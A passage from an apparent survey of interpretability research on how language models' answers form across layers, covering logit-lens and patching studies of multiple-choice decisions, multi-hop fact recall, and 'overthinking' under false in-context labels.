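The other models' answers are less settled at this layer. Llama's average of 1.52 means that a different option is still ahead on at least 18 and possibly as many as 52 of the 100 questions. Its accuracy rises 17 points in the later layers. Mistral's choice is partly readable before its decision layer. It already scores 45% there, while guessing on 100 questions would usually score between 17% and 33%. The idea that a model's answer is fixed at one layer fits Qwen well, but in the other three models, later layers still change many answers.

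### How fixed the layer is

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the decision layer as a fixed property of each model. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, it falls at the model's usual depth. Both exceptions are on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where it moves from layer 32 to 33 in Granite and from layer 18 to 23 in Llama.

Llama's shift from layer 18 on CommonsenseQA to layer 23 on SuperGPQA does not necessarily mean that the model decides later on hard questions. Its final accuracy on SuperGPQA is only 32%, and the average rank of its chosen option drops by 0.53 at layer 23, about half the drop at layer 18 on CommonsenseQA. With 100 questions, each average rank has a standard error of about 0.1, so if two layers have drops of around 0.5, chance could determine which drop is larger. The definition also gives a layer for any model, even one whose ranking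 changes gradually, so the layer number without the size of the drop is little evidence of how sudden the decision is.

Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on each dataset, using LoRA and one pass through 8,000 to 10,000 questions, left the decision layer unchanged in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it returned to layer 18. Changing the number of options from four to three or five didn't move the decision layer in either model.

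Fine-tuning did change what happens after the decision layer. Llama's final accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 80% to 86%, while its accuracy at layer 18 fell from 63% to 60%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its final accuracy rose from 59% to 65%, while its accuracy at layer 18 fell from 45% to 40%. These differences are small for a sample of 100 questions, but they suggest that Llama's improvement came mostly from the later layers, or at least became readable only there.

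Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that the decision layer reflects the architecture and is not an artefact of training. A short run of LoRA can't establish this, because it starts from pretrained weights, and one would expect the same stability if pretraining had fixed the layer's depth. A better test would compare models with the same architecture and different training. The decision layer comes earlier in the larger models, at 56% of the depth in the 8-billion-parameter model and 80% in the 2-billion one, but the four models come from four developers, so size is not the only difference.

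The format of the labels matters more. On QASC, a dataset of questions that require combining facts, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal replaced the letters with Arabic numerals (1, 2, 3, 4) or Roman numerals (i, ii, iii, iv), keeping each label to one token. The layer with the largest drop stayed at 25 in Qwen and 18 in Llama. With letters, Qwen's accuracy was 70% at layer 25 and 72% at the end. With Arabic numerals it was 73% and 75%, and with Roman numerals it was 57% and 77%.

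So Qwen handles Roman numerals at least as well as letters, but the right answer often becomes readable only after the point where the model supposedly decides. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that exam questions in the training data use letters and Arabic numerals more often than Roman numerals. Llama's pattern is less regular. With Arabic numerals it is already at 43% before layer 18, so its jump at that layer is smaller than with letters.

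### Whether the choice exists before the lens shows it

Near-chance accuracy before the decision layer might mean that the model hasn't chosen yet, or that the lens can't decode the choice. One of the paper's own experiments, which Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal regard as preliminary, makes the second explanation more plausible. When Qwen wrote out solutions to maths word problems, the token it finally produced also settled at around layer 25, although less clearly. Layer 25 may therefore be the depth at which the unembedding matrix can first decode Qwen's hidden states on any task, rather than a layer that specialises in choosing.

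Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the lens with patching on multiple-choice questions. They ran Olmo 7B Instruct on two versions of the same question, one with the correct answer at A and one with it at B. They took the hidden state at the last position in the B version and inserted it into the A version, one layer at a time. This keeps the set of labels the same and changes only which label is correct, unlike moving a state between reviews and exam questions.

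Inserting the state before layer 24 left the answer largely unchanged. Inserting it at layer 24 switched the model's answer from A to B, and the later layers didn't undo the switch. The plain logit lens showed the largest increases for the chosen letter at layers 26 and 29, so Olmo's hidden state contained enough information to determine the answer at least two layers before the lens showed the first large increase. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a couple of layers to turn this information into higher scores for the right token. The same test on Qwen3-4B would show whether a state from just before layer 25 already determines the answer.

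Olmo's layer 24 had this role both on the simple colour questions and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. This is independent evidence that the important layers depend more on the model than on the dataset, although the lens can point to the wrong layers.

In Llama, the two kinds of evidence agree more closely. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly until a persuasive passage leads it to a wrong option. They kept the passage in the prompt and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output from a run without the passage. In each of the four model families, one or a few heads in the middle layers restored most of the probability of the right answer. In Llama-3, head 24 in layer 17 had the strongest effect. If they number the layers from zero, as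 many programs do, this is the 18th layer, where Llama's decision also appears in the lens.

The head also seems to matter for the choice in ordinary prompts. In the three directions that Sun and colleagues plotted, the hidden states show little grouping by option before the head and form four separate clusters after it. The head copies information already present in the hidden states at whichever option its attention selects. The choice therefore reaches the last position at layer 17, but the model may have evaluated the options in earlier layers and at other positions.

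Other studies also attribute the choice mainly to attention. Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the effect at layer 24 in Olmo to a single head. They decoded each sub-layer's output separately and found that the MLPs raise the scores of all four letters together, while attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 raises the chosen letter above the others. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, had earlier found "correct letter" heads in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but their explanation of these heads held only partly when they gave the options random labels.

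### Choosing a position before its letter

Random labels also change how the answer develops in the lens. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D. They switched abruptly to Q, Z, R and X at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. Patching placed the switch at the same late depth in Olmo, so the delay isn't only a problem with the lens. When the labels were 1 to 4, the probability of the letters A to D stayed near zero.

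Another patching experiment kept the correct option in the same place in the list and changed only its label, from a letter to a number. This time, layer 29 had the decisive effect instead of layer 24. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may represent the position of the chosen option and layer 29 may supply the label at that position. If so, when the labels are unusual, Olmo chooses an option first and then finds its letter, the reverse of the order Gupta and colleagues describe.

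Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar order by looking at more than the last position. Using easy school science questions, they trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to predict which option the model would choose. At the line break after the last option, before the prompt has asked for an answer, the probes could predict the choice in the middle layers. At the positions just before the answer, the probes became accurate only in later layers.

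Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order to test whether the probes had picked up the option's position or its letter. The same probes then gave only the right position at the line break after the list, and only the right letter in late layers just before the answer. Checking the lens only for A, B, C or D would miss a choice stored as a position, and applying it only to the last token would also miss anything stored at the end of the list.

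However, the probe results don't show that the model uses this early choice. Wong and colleagues patched only the part of the hidden state that the probes relied on. Patching it at the end of the list barely changed the answer. The patch had a strong effect only at the last position, an opening bracket just before the letter. The early signal may be a by-product, or the model may use it together with information that the patch left out.

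A different early signal did affect the answer. After each option, another probe could detect whether the model would choose it. Wong and colleagues took the values along this probe's single direction from a run in which, say, A was right and inserted them after the options with the same letters in a run in which A was wrong. This closed about 75% of the gap in A's logit between the two runs in Llama and 38% in Qwen. At least part of the evaluation therefore takes place at the options themselves, and the last position can draw on it later, which is compatible with chance accuracy at that position in early layers.

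## Recalling facts and combining them: when the answer becomes readable

When a prompt lists no options, the model has to produce the answer itself. The simplest case is recalling a single fact stored in the weights, such as the capital of Poland. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used the logit lens to follow such answers in four GPT-2 models, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. A typical prompt contains one worked example, about the capital of Somalia, followed by "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:".

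### The country before the capital

GPT2-Medium has 24 layers, numbered from zero. At the last position, layers 0 to 11 decode to nonsense. The top token is " Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18, then " Warsaw" from layer 19 to the output. Merullo and colleagues compare this to a computer function that takes a country and returns its capital. The function's argument appears first (argument formation), then its result (function application), and after that the top token no longer changes (saturation).

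The tests covered 248 countries and territories, 1,567 verbs to put into the past tense, and 200 questions about the colour of an object, whose worked example showed that the answer should start with a capital letter. In most of the models, the argument rises first on average, and the answer overtakes it about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The pattern looks sharper in larger models.

These curves average the reciprocal rank (1 divided by the rank) over correctly answered prompts. The paper doesn't report how many individual prompts follow the pattern, so the pattern may be typical or may be strong in only a minority of cases.

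The country appears at the last position, where the input is a colon, so attention must have brought it there from earlier in the prompt. This rules out at least the lens error that Belrose and colleagues found in BLOOM, where the top token is often just the input token.

### What the update adds

At layer 19, the lens still shows " Poland" after the attention sub-layer and shows " Warsaw" only after the MLP has added its output. Merullo and colleagues saved this MLP output, then ran the model on text unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with " China". When they replaced the outputs of the last few MLPs with the saved vector, the top prediction became " Beijing".

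Across all countries, the right capital became the top token in 21.3% of cases. Vectors saved in the same way for the other two tasks, capitalisation and past tense, succeeded in 53.5% and 7.8% of cases. The average reciprocal rank of the right capital rose from about 1/10 to about 1/3, and nearly two-thirds of that 1/3 comes from the cases where the right capital ranked first. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect. Sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

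The inserted vector is the same for every country, so it can't contain the fact that Beijing belongs to China. Leaving normalisation aside, it adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. These invented numbers show how it could still produce the right answer:

| Token | Logit, China prompt | Logit, France prompt | Added by the vector | Result for China | Result for France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
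| " China" | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| " France" | 3 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| " Beijing" | 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| " Paris" | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The hidden state must already favour Beijing over Paris, and the vector only raises capitals above countries. The attention sub-layers keep running during the intervention, so they may also supply part of the fact. The measured ranks fit this account, since the right capital already ranked around tenth in the nonsense text before the intervention. So when the lens shows " China", much of the fact may already be present, and the MLP may mainly determine what kind of answer comes out. This would be the opposite of the order in multiple-choice questions, where the kind of label comes first and the particular label later.

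Subtracting the capitalisation vector has the opposite effect to adding it. The intact GPT2-Medium gave the correctly capitalised colour in 41% of cases, and removing the top third of its MLPs reduced this to 4.5%. Adding the vector in place of those MLPs raised the rate to 29.5%, while subtracting it lowered the rate to zero.

On GPT-J, the capitalisation vector worked very well, but the effects for capital cities and past tenses were weak. One possible reason is that hidden states hold a lot besides meaning, such as a word's spelling. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that this kind of arithmetic works only within a semantic subspace of the hidden state.

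### Where the pattern is missing

If the prompt already contains "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", the country never becomes the top token. " Warsaw" becomes the top token at layer 16, three layers earlier than when the model has to recall it. Copied words don't always appear early, though. In the 2020 post, the repeated word " plasma" appeared only in the last few layers.

Copied answers also depend much less on the MLPs. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 of BLOOM's MLPs, with 39 billion parameters in total, and repeated the colour questions. Accuracy fell to 1% when the model had to capitalise the colour, but dropped by only 17% when it could copy the word unchanged.

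The pattern is also missing for relations that aren't one-to-one. GPT2-Medium names a person's nationality correctly 73% of the time and a country's official language 71% of the time, but the person or country never rises noticeably in the lens beforehand. Noun plurals are one-to-one, yet the model seems to use the pattern for them only some of the time.

Merullo and colleagues point out that Geva and colleagues (2023) found a different route for recalling facts, in which the model gathers facts about " Poland" at the position of " Poland" itself and attention later moves the answer to the last position. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the country shows up in the lens when the model hasn't gathered those facts, so attention copies the plain country name and a later MLP has to convert it into the answer. If so, the argument-then-function pattern is one way of recalling a fact, and a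 model may still have retrieved the answer normally when the argument never appears in the lens.

### Answers of more than one token

" Warsaw" can be a single token, but "New York City" takes three, and each token has its own prediction trajectory. Gupta and colleagues traced such answers with tuned lenses on MQuAKE, a dataset of factual questions. They recorded the first layer at which each token of a correct answer reached rank 1.

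In the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer reaches rank 1 at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The order is the same for the last layer at which each token crosses a given rank. Single-token answers appear at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer appears at about layer 25 in both.

The later tokens are easier to predict because the model has the earlier ones as context. Once "New York" is in the text, " City" is a likely continuation even without the question. The averages also cover different questions, which may explain part of the difference. For three-token answers in Pythia, the average for the first position covers 409 prompts, while the average for the third covers 924.

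Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer needs more layers because the model has to anticipate the rest. Word frequency may also explain some of this, because names that the tokeniser splits tend to be rarer.

The main result includes only correct answers because it is hard to tell where a wrong one ends. If the right answer has three tokens, the researchers know to follow three. But a model might continue "The capital of USA is" with "New York", which has two, or with "the best city in the world", which isn't an attempt at the fact. In an appendix, they had Gemini 2.5 pick out the wrong answers that were real attempts and mark where each one ends. In these answers, the first token still took more layers than the later ones, but long answers no longer took more layers than single-token ones, so the claim that longer answers need more depth holds only for facts the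 model gets right.

### Questions that need two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must find John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't name, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call each step a hop and Lennon the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked where in the network each step happens. They compared questions that a model answers correctly with questions where it can recall each fact separately but fails to combine them.

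A model can also get such questions right without combining facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues note in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that it may have seen the first entity and the answer together in training, or may guess a common answer. Biran and colleagues therefore dropped questions that a model could still answer after they removed either the song title or the words "the performer of".

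The main method was Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model generate a description of it. In early layers, Patchscopes can decode "John Lennon" from the hidden state at " Imagine" even though the name isn't among the top tokens in the logit lens. The table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared, for correctly answered questions before the slash and for failures after it.

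| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at the end of the first hop | Answer at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 |

Biran and colleagues found that the bridge entity appears before the answer, on average, in all six models they tested. They conclude that early layers resolve the first hop, attention carries the result to the last position, and later layers resolve the second hop. If the first hop is resolved late, the remaining layers may not store the fact needed for the second. The Llama 3 models resolve the bridge entity clearly later when they fail than when they succeed, but Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B resolve it slightly earlier when they fail.

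The layer numbers are also approximate. The researchers inserted each hidden state at every layer of the second prompt, sampled three texts per insertion and counted a success if any text named the entity. A state from layer 9 could therefore count as a success even if it contained only "performer of Imagine" and the model identified the performer while processing the second prompt.

In their more direct test, called back-patching, they take the hidden state at one position in a later layer and insert it at the same position in an earlier layer, using the same prompt, so the layers in between process it a second time. For 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, this produced the right answer with at least one pair of layers.

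The researchers found these pairs by trying combinations of a later source layer and an earlier target layer, and a 32-layer model has 496 of them. If each combination had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, at least one would work for about 39% of questions. The combinations aren't independent, and at the last position the successes cluster where a late state goes into an early layer, as the explanation predicts. So the figures show that a second pass can help, but they overstate how often a pair chosen in advance would work.

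Writing down the intermediate step has a similar effect, because once the model writes "John Lennon", the name enters at the first layer and every layer can use it. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better in practice than back-patching.

### Other reasons why two facts fail to combine

The bridge entity may also be in a form that later layers can't use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) examines models trained on a simple two-hop task. The models learn the bridge entity as the output of one fact and the input of another, but the task doesn't explicitly require them to treat the two as the same thing. Adding training sequences that map each bridge entity to itself restored two-hop answers. The logit lens decodes the output form, so a bridge entity could rank first in the lens and still be useless to layers that need the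 input form.

How the model learned the facts also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, which rules out memorised shortcuts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one.

None of this sets a fixed limit. Redwood Research tested larger models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" without letting them write out any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. These accuracy figures don't show which layers carried out the steps.

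### The answer before the intermediate step

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes transformers as carrying out an internal chain of thought across their layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports logit lens readings that fit this description, with the bridge entity already highly probable by layer 5, where the second hop begins. But the bridge entity may not come before the answer in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops and often found the final answer at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity.

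They compared the layer where the answer first appears at the last position with the layer where the first bridge entity appears at the subject, the entity the question starts from. Among questions where both could be decoded in Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared in an earlier layer for 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions.

Liu and colleagues propose that the last position recalls likely answers directly from the surrounding words, while other positions work through the chain. Attention in later layers then extracts the answer. On this account, back-patching helps because it strengthens the early recall, so its success is consistent with both explanations.

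The 70% figure is weaker evidence for an early answer than it seems. Patchscopes produces noisy text from early layers, and common names, such as those of countries, can turn up in it by chance. On four-hop questions, the answer appears at layer 4.2 on average, before the bridge entity at layer 5.6. That gap shrank to less than 0.2 layers after the researchers discarded the 90% of texts least similar to the questions. On the same questions in GPT-J, the answer appears about four layers after the first bridge entity.

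Intervention experiments are also inconclusive. Corrupting early hidden states at the last few positions greatly reduces the probability of the right answer in GPT-J, but has a much smaller effect in Llama 3, where the early answers are clearest. Llama 3 thus seems to depend less on these early answers, which may be mere associations that it hardly uses. However, the corruption also removes other information at those positions.

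Biran and colleagues had similar evidence. In three of their six models, the answer appears at the last position in a slightly earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity does, even though the bridge entity appears at " Imagine" in an even earlier layer. A lens applied only to the last position could therefore show the steps in the wrong order.

### Combining facts given in the text

In all these questions, the model has to both recall facts and combine them. The family stories that Curth and colleagues used only require combining facts, because the text states every relationship the model needs and contains no distracting details. For example, one two-hop story reads "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model has to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter.

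In GPT-2 and Pythia models fully fine-tuned on the stories, the answers to harder stories became readable in later layers than the answers to easier ones. LoRA training didn't have this effect. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 stories, scored only the answer token and replaced the names with labels such as "Person1" and "Person2" so that the models couldn't memorise families. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of familiar length.

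The LoRA models, trained on stories of up to ten hops, solved stories of 11 to 15 hops without losing accuracy, while the fully fine-tuned models got worse on these longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had learned to spread the work over all their layers, leaving none for extra steps. This is plausible but untested, and full fine-tuning did other damage too. It raised the largest GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14 to over 1,000, while LoRA raised it only to 14.5.

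Patching suggests that both groups start combining relationships before they reach the question. When the researchers changed one relationship in a story, the effect reached the last position through the positions of later family words. The lens at the last position can't show this work, so an answer that appears late there doesn't mean the model started late.

### What a next-token reading leaves out

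The probability of a long answer is a product with one factor per token:

$$P(\text{New York City}) = P(\text{New}) \cdot P(\text{York} \mid \text{New}) \cdot P(\text{City} \mid \text{New York})$$

At the last position of the question, the lens shows only the probability of the answer's first token. If " New" ranks first at layer 27, the model may be about to write New York, New Delhi or New Zealand. The probabilities of the later tokens appear at later positions, where the model has already read part of its own answer. So "New York City" as a whole does not become readable at any single layer.

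Interventions also work less well when a word is split into several tokens. GPT2-Medium has a single token for "purple" but splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple". "Pur" begins many other words, so it has no close connection to the colour. Merullo and colleagues compared 100 words that stay whole when capitalised with 100 that split, and their capitalisation vector was much less effective on the second group.

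The model may also begin its reply with something other than the answer. Without a worked example, GPT2-Medium answers the question about Poland with "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". Where this sentence starts, the lens shows " Poland" for five layers near the end, then " The" at the output, and never " Warsaw". Inserting the capital-city vector into the late MLPs raised the share of questions that the model answered immediately with the capital from 5.6% to 33%, so the original score was low partly because of how the model starts its reply.

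Curth and colleagues avoided answers split across several tokens by leaving out in-law relationships, which take several tokens in most models. Even so, Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on ten-hop stories was up to 50% in the middle layers but fell to 10% at the output, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. They suspect this happened because the prompt lacked the chat format this model expects. So when the final token isn't the answer, the model may have switched to a different output format rather than a different answer.

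## Overthinking: correct answers in middle layers, wrong answers at the output

Here, a model overthinks when decoding from an intermediate layer gives higher accuracy on a set of questions than decoding from the final layer. Phi-4-Reasoning did this on the ten-hop family stories, probably because the chat format was missing. Since the definition compares average accuracies, it doesn't show how many individual answers change from right to wrong.

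### Origins in image classifiers

*Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) introduced this sense of "overthinking". The researchers attached six small classifiers at different depths of image-recognition networks and trained each one to name the object in the picture. They say a network overthinks an image whenever one of these internal classifiers is right. If the final answer is also right, the later layers only wasted computation, but if it is wrong, the researchers call the effect destructive.

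VGG-16, one of the networks tested, misclassified 41% of the images in a test with 200 categories. For about two in five of these errors, at least one internal classifier had the right answer. The highest such share in any of the tests was about half.

That count overstates the harm because it allows six attempts. Two classifiers that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, give at least one right answer on 84% of images, even though neither is better than the other. With the original weights unchanged, VGG-16's best internal classifier had an overall accuracy of 59.3%, compared with 58.6% for the network itself. In the other three networks, no internal classifier matched the final accuracy, so by the definition used here they didn't overthink on this test.

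A much larger effect appeared in a network with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker had trained into it. The network classified almost any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On such pictures, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the sixth 38%, and the final layer 12%. The square triggers the wrong answer only in the late layers. False demonstrations in a prompt seem to affect language models in a similar way.

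Overthinking can also refer to the long chains of reasoning that some models write out. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut such reasoning off after each line and made the model answer immediately. They call the overthinking harmful if the model would have answered correctly at an earlier line but ends up wrong. Stopping at the first line that gives the right answer raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, though only someone who already knows the answer can stop there. Each token of written reasoning takes a pass through all the layers, whereas the overthinking in this section happens between layers within a single pass.

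### Prompts with false labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) applied the idea to GPT-style models, using the logit lens instead of trained classifiers. They were concerned that models imitate errors in their prompts, as when a code model given buggy examples writes buggy code.

The experiments used 11 models, all now old: GPT-J, GPT2-XL, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), four sizes of Pythia, Llama-2-7B, and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-J, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX. The 14 datasets cover sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases, inference and topics. In a toy task called Unnatural, the model classifies a word as naming a plant or vegetable, a sport, or an animal.

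Each prompt contains up to 40 demonstrations (20 for GPT2-XL, which has a shorter context window), followed by an input to classify. In one version, all the labels are true. In the other, a cyclic permutation shifts every label to a different class, so all the labels are false but follow the same mapping throughout the prompt. For news articles, business stories might carry the label "Science", science stories "World", world news "Sports" and sports stories "Business". The researchers drew 1,000 sets of demonstrations for each model and dataset.

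"Overthinking the Truth" measures calibrated accuracy, because language models often favour one label regardless of the input. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 and 0.8 on two positive film reviews, and 0.7 and 0.6 on two negative ones. "Positive" wins every time, so the ordinary accuracy is 50%, even though the model gives "Positive" a higher probability on the positive reviews. With two labels, calibrated accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. The median is 0.75 for "Positive" and 0.25 for "Negative", so all four answers count as right. With $k$ labels, the threshold is the $(k-1)/k$ quantile, so with four labels the correct label's probability must be in the top quarter of that label's probabilities over the dataset.

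Calibrated accuracy suits the logit lens because it removes any constant bias for or against a label at a given layer. But it also makes the results less informative, because a layer can score 100% and still rank " Positive" first for every review. A program that stopped at that layer would need the medians from many other reviews to get the answers right. Without calibration, the results from GPT-J's early layers are noisier and sometimes no better than a baseline, but the researchers still find overthinking on most datasets.

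At the final layer with 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's average accuracy is 65.5% with true labels and 37.4% with false ones, a gap of about 28 percentage points. Random guessing would also average about 37% across the 14 datasets, but GPT-J's errors aren't random. On tasks with more than two labels, 40 false demonstrations make it choose the shifted label about twice as often as it does without any. It is still far from applying the shift consistently, which would give an accuracy of 0%.

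### Where the curves diverge

In the early layers, accuracy is similar with true and false labels. In later layers, it keeps rising with true labels but falls with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call the depth where the two accuracies diverge the critical layer, and define it as the layer where the gap between them first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, the critical layer is between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. It is between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B, at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 10 and 13 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX.

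The half-size rule doesn't by itself show a sudden change. GPT-J has 28 layers, so a gap that grew by the same amount at every layer would reach half its final size at layer 14 on every dataset. The shape of the curves is better evidence, since they stay close together before that point. The gaps in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-NeoX also reach half their final size well before the middle of the network, so steady growth can't explain those results.

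When the researchers removed all of GPT-J's layers after layer 16, accuracy with false labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%. With true labels, it fell by only 1.5 points. Stopping at layer 16 gave better results than the full model on 15 of 16 tasks, counting Unnatural and a variant of the film reviews with the labels "A" and "B".

The other models also have a layer that beats the final one on most tasks when the labels are false, but the strength of the evidence varies. Stopping Llama-2-7B at layer 19 helped on all 16 tasks. For four of the 11 models, the best reported result is that stopping early helped on 11 of the 16 tasks, and 16 coin flips would give at least 11 heads about one time in ten. The exit layer ranges from 5 in Pythia-6.9B to 36 in GPT2-XL, so the researchers probably chose it after seeing the curves. Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens to find overthinking in more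 models.

### Why attention might be responsible

Halawi and colleagues explain the late divergence by the way attention works. A head in layer 20 at the last position reads the hidden states at the same depth in earlier positions. It can identify the label the prompt assigns to plants only if the hidden states at the label tokens encode which labels came after plants. If this information appears only in the middle layers, no early head can use it. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't encode whether a demonstration is correct until after the critical layers.

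If they are right, removing only the late attention heads should work about as well as removing whole layers, and removing only the late MLPs should do little. The table shows the average calibrated accuracy, in percent, after removing components above layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The standard errors are about 1.5 points.

| Model and labels | Full model | Late layers removed | Late heads removed | Late MLPs removed |
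|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, false | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J, true | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL, false | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL, true | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, false | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, true | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

GPT-J fits the prediction almost perfectly, and GPT2-XL fits it roughly. GPT-NeoX doesn't fit, because removing its late heads slightly lowers its accuracy with false labels. Removing its late layers raises that accuracy by only 0.9 points, so it shows little overthinking at this depth. The evidence that late attention heads cause overthinking therefore comes mostly from GPT-J.

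### False induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came after it. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads in late layers that match inputs by class instead of by exact token. These heads, which they call false induction heads, attend to the labels in earlier demonstrations, attend more to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new input, and raise the probability of the labels they attend to.

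To measure the first two properties, they computed a prefix-matching score for each head:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} \alpha_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} \alpha_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the head's attention from the new input to the label of demonstration $i$, $c_i$ is the true class of that demonstration's input, $c$ is the true class of the new input, and $K$ is the number of possible labels. Dividing by $K-1$ makes the score zero for a head that attends equally to all labels, if the classes are equally common.

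Suppose a prompt for Unnatural labels "tomato" and "garlic" as sports, "hockey" and "tennis" as animals, and "horse" and "cat" as plants. The new input is "beet". These are invented attention weights for three heads:

| What the head attends to | Labels after the two plants | The four other labels | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly labels after plants | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.20/2 = 0.60 |
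| All labels equally | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 − 0.60/2 = 0 |
| The words "tomato" and "garlic" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Only the head with a score of 0.60 would pick out "sport" as the label for "beet". The formula doesn't depend on whether the labels are false, so the same head could pick out "plant/vegetable" in a prompt with true labels. The word "false" therefore describes the labels better than it describes the head.

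In GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the scores are low in the early layers and rise around the critical layers. To test whether high-scoring heads cause the errors, the researchers set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero. They chose these heads using only Unnatural, but removing them also helped on the real datasets. On average, it closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false labels, while accuracy with true labels fell by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect and sometimes widened the gap. On Unnatural, removing up to 75 of the top-scoring heads helped even more.

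The 38.9% is an average of percentages, so datasets with small gaps can distort it. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, the ablation closed 116% of the gap when labels were randomly assigned, but removing five random heads also closed 47%. When only half the demonstrations had false labels, the average reduction was 15%, and the gap grew on some datasets, including Ethos (hate speech) and SICK (inference).

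For the third property, the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output and compared the logits of the false and true labels. On Unnatural, the five heads favoured the false label by 6.5 logits on average. A hundred sets of five random heads averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

The difference shows that these heads write in the direction of the false label. But they probably don't add 6.5 to the model's real logits. The calculation normalises each head's output separately, so a weak head gets the same score as a strong one that writes in the same direction.

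### What setting a head to zero can show

Setting a head's output to zero removes both what it contributes on a particular prompt and what it adds on average across all prompts. If that average is far from zero, later layers receive hidden states unlike any they received in training. Halawi and colleagues mention this as a possible reason their ablation didn't close more of the gap, and suggest replacing each head's output with its average instead.

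Their own results contain a sign of such damage. With true labels, removing GPT-NeoX's late MLPs lowers accuracy by almost 5 points, but removing the late MLPs and the late heads together has almost no effect. The late MLPs can therefore hardly be essential. More likely, accuracy drops because the late heads write something harmful when they run without the MLPs.

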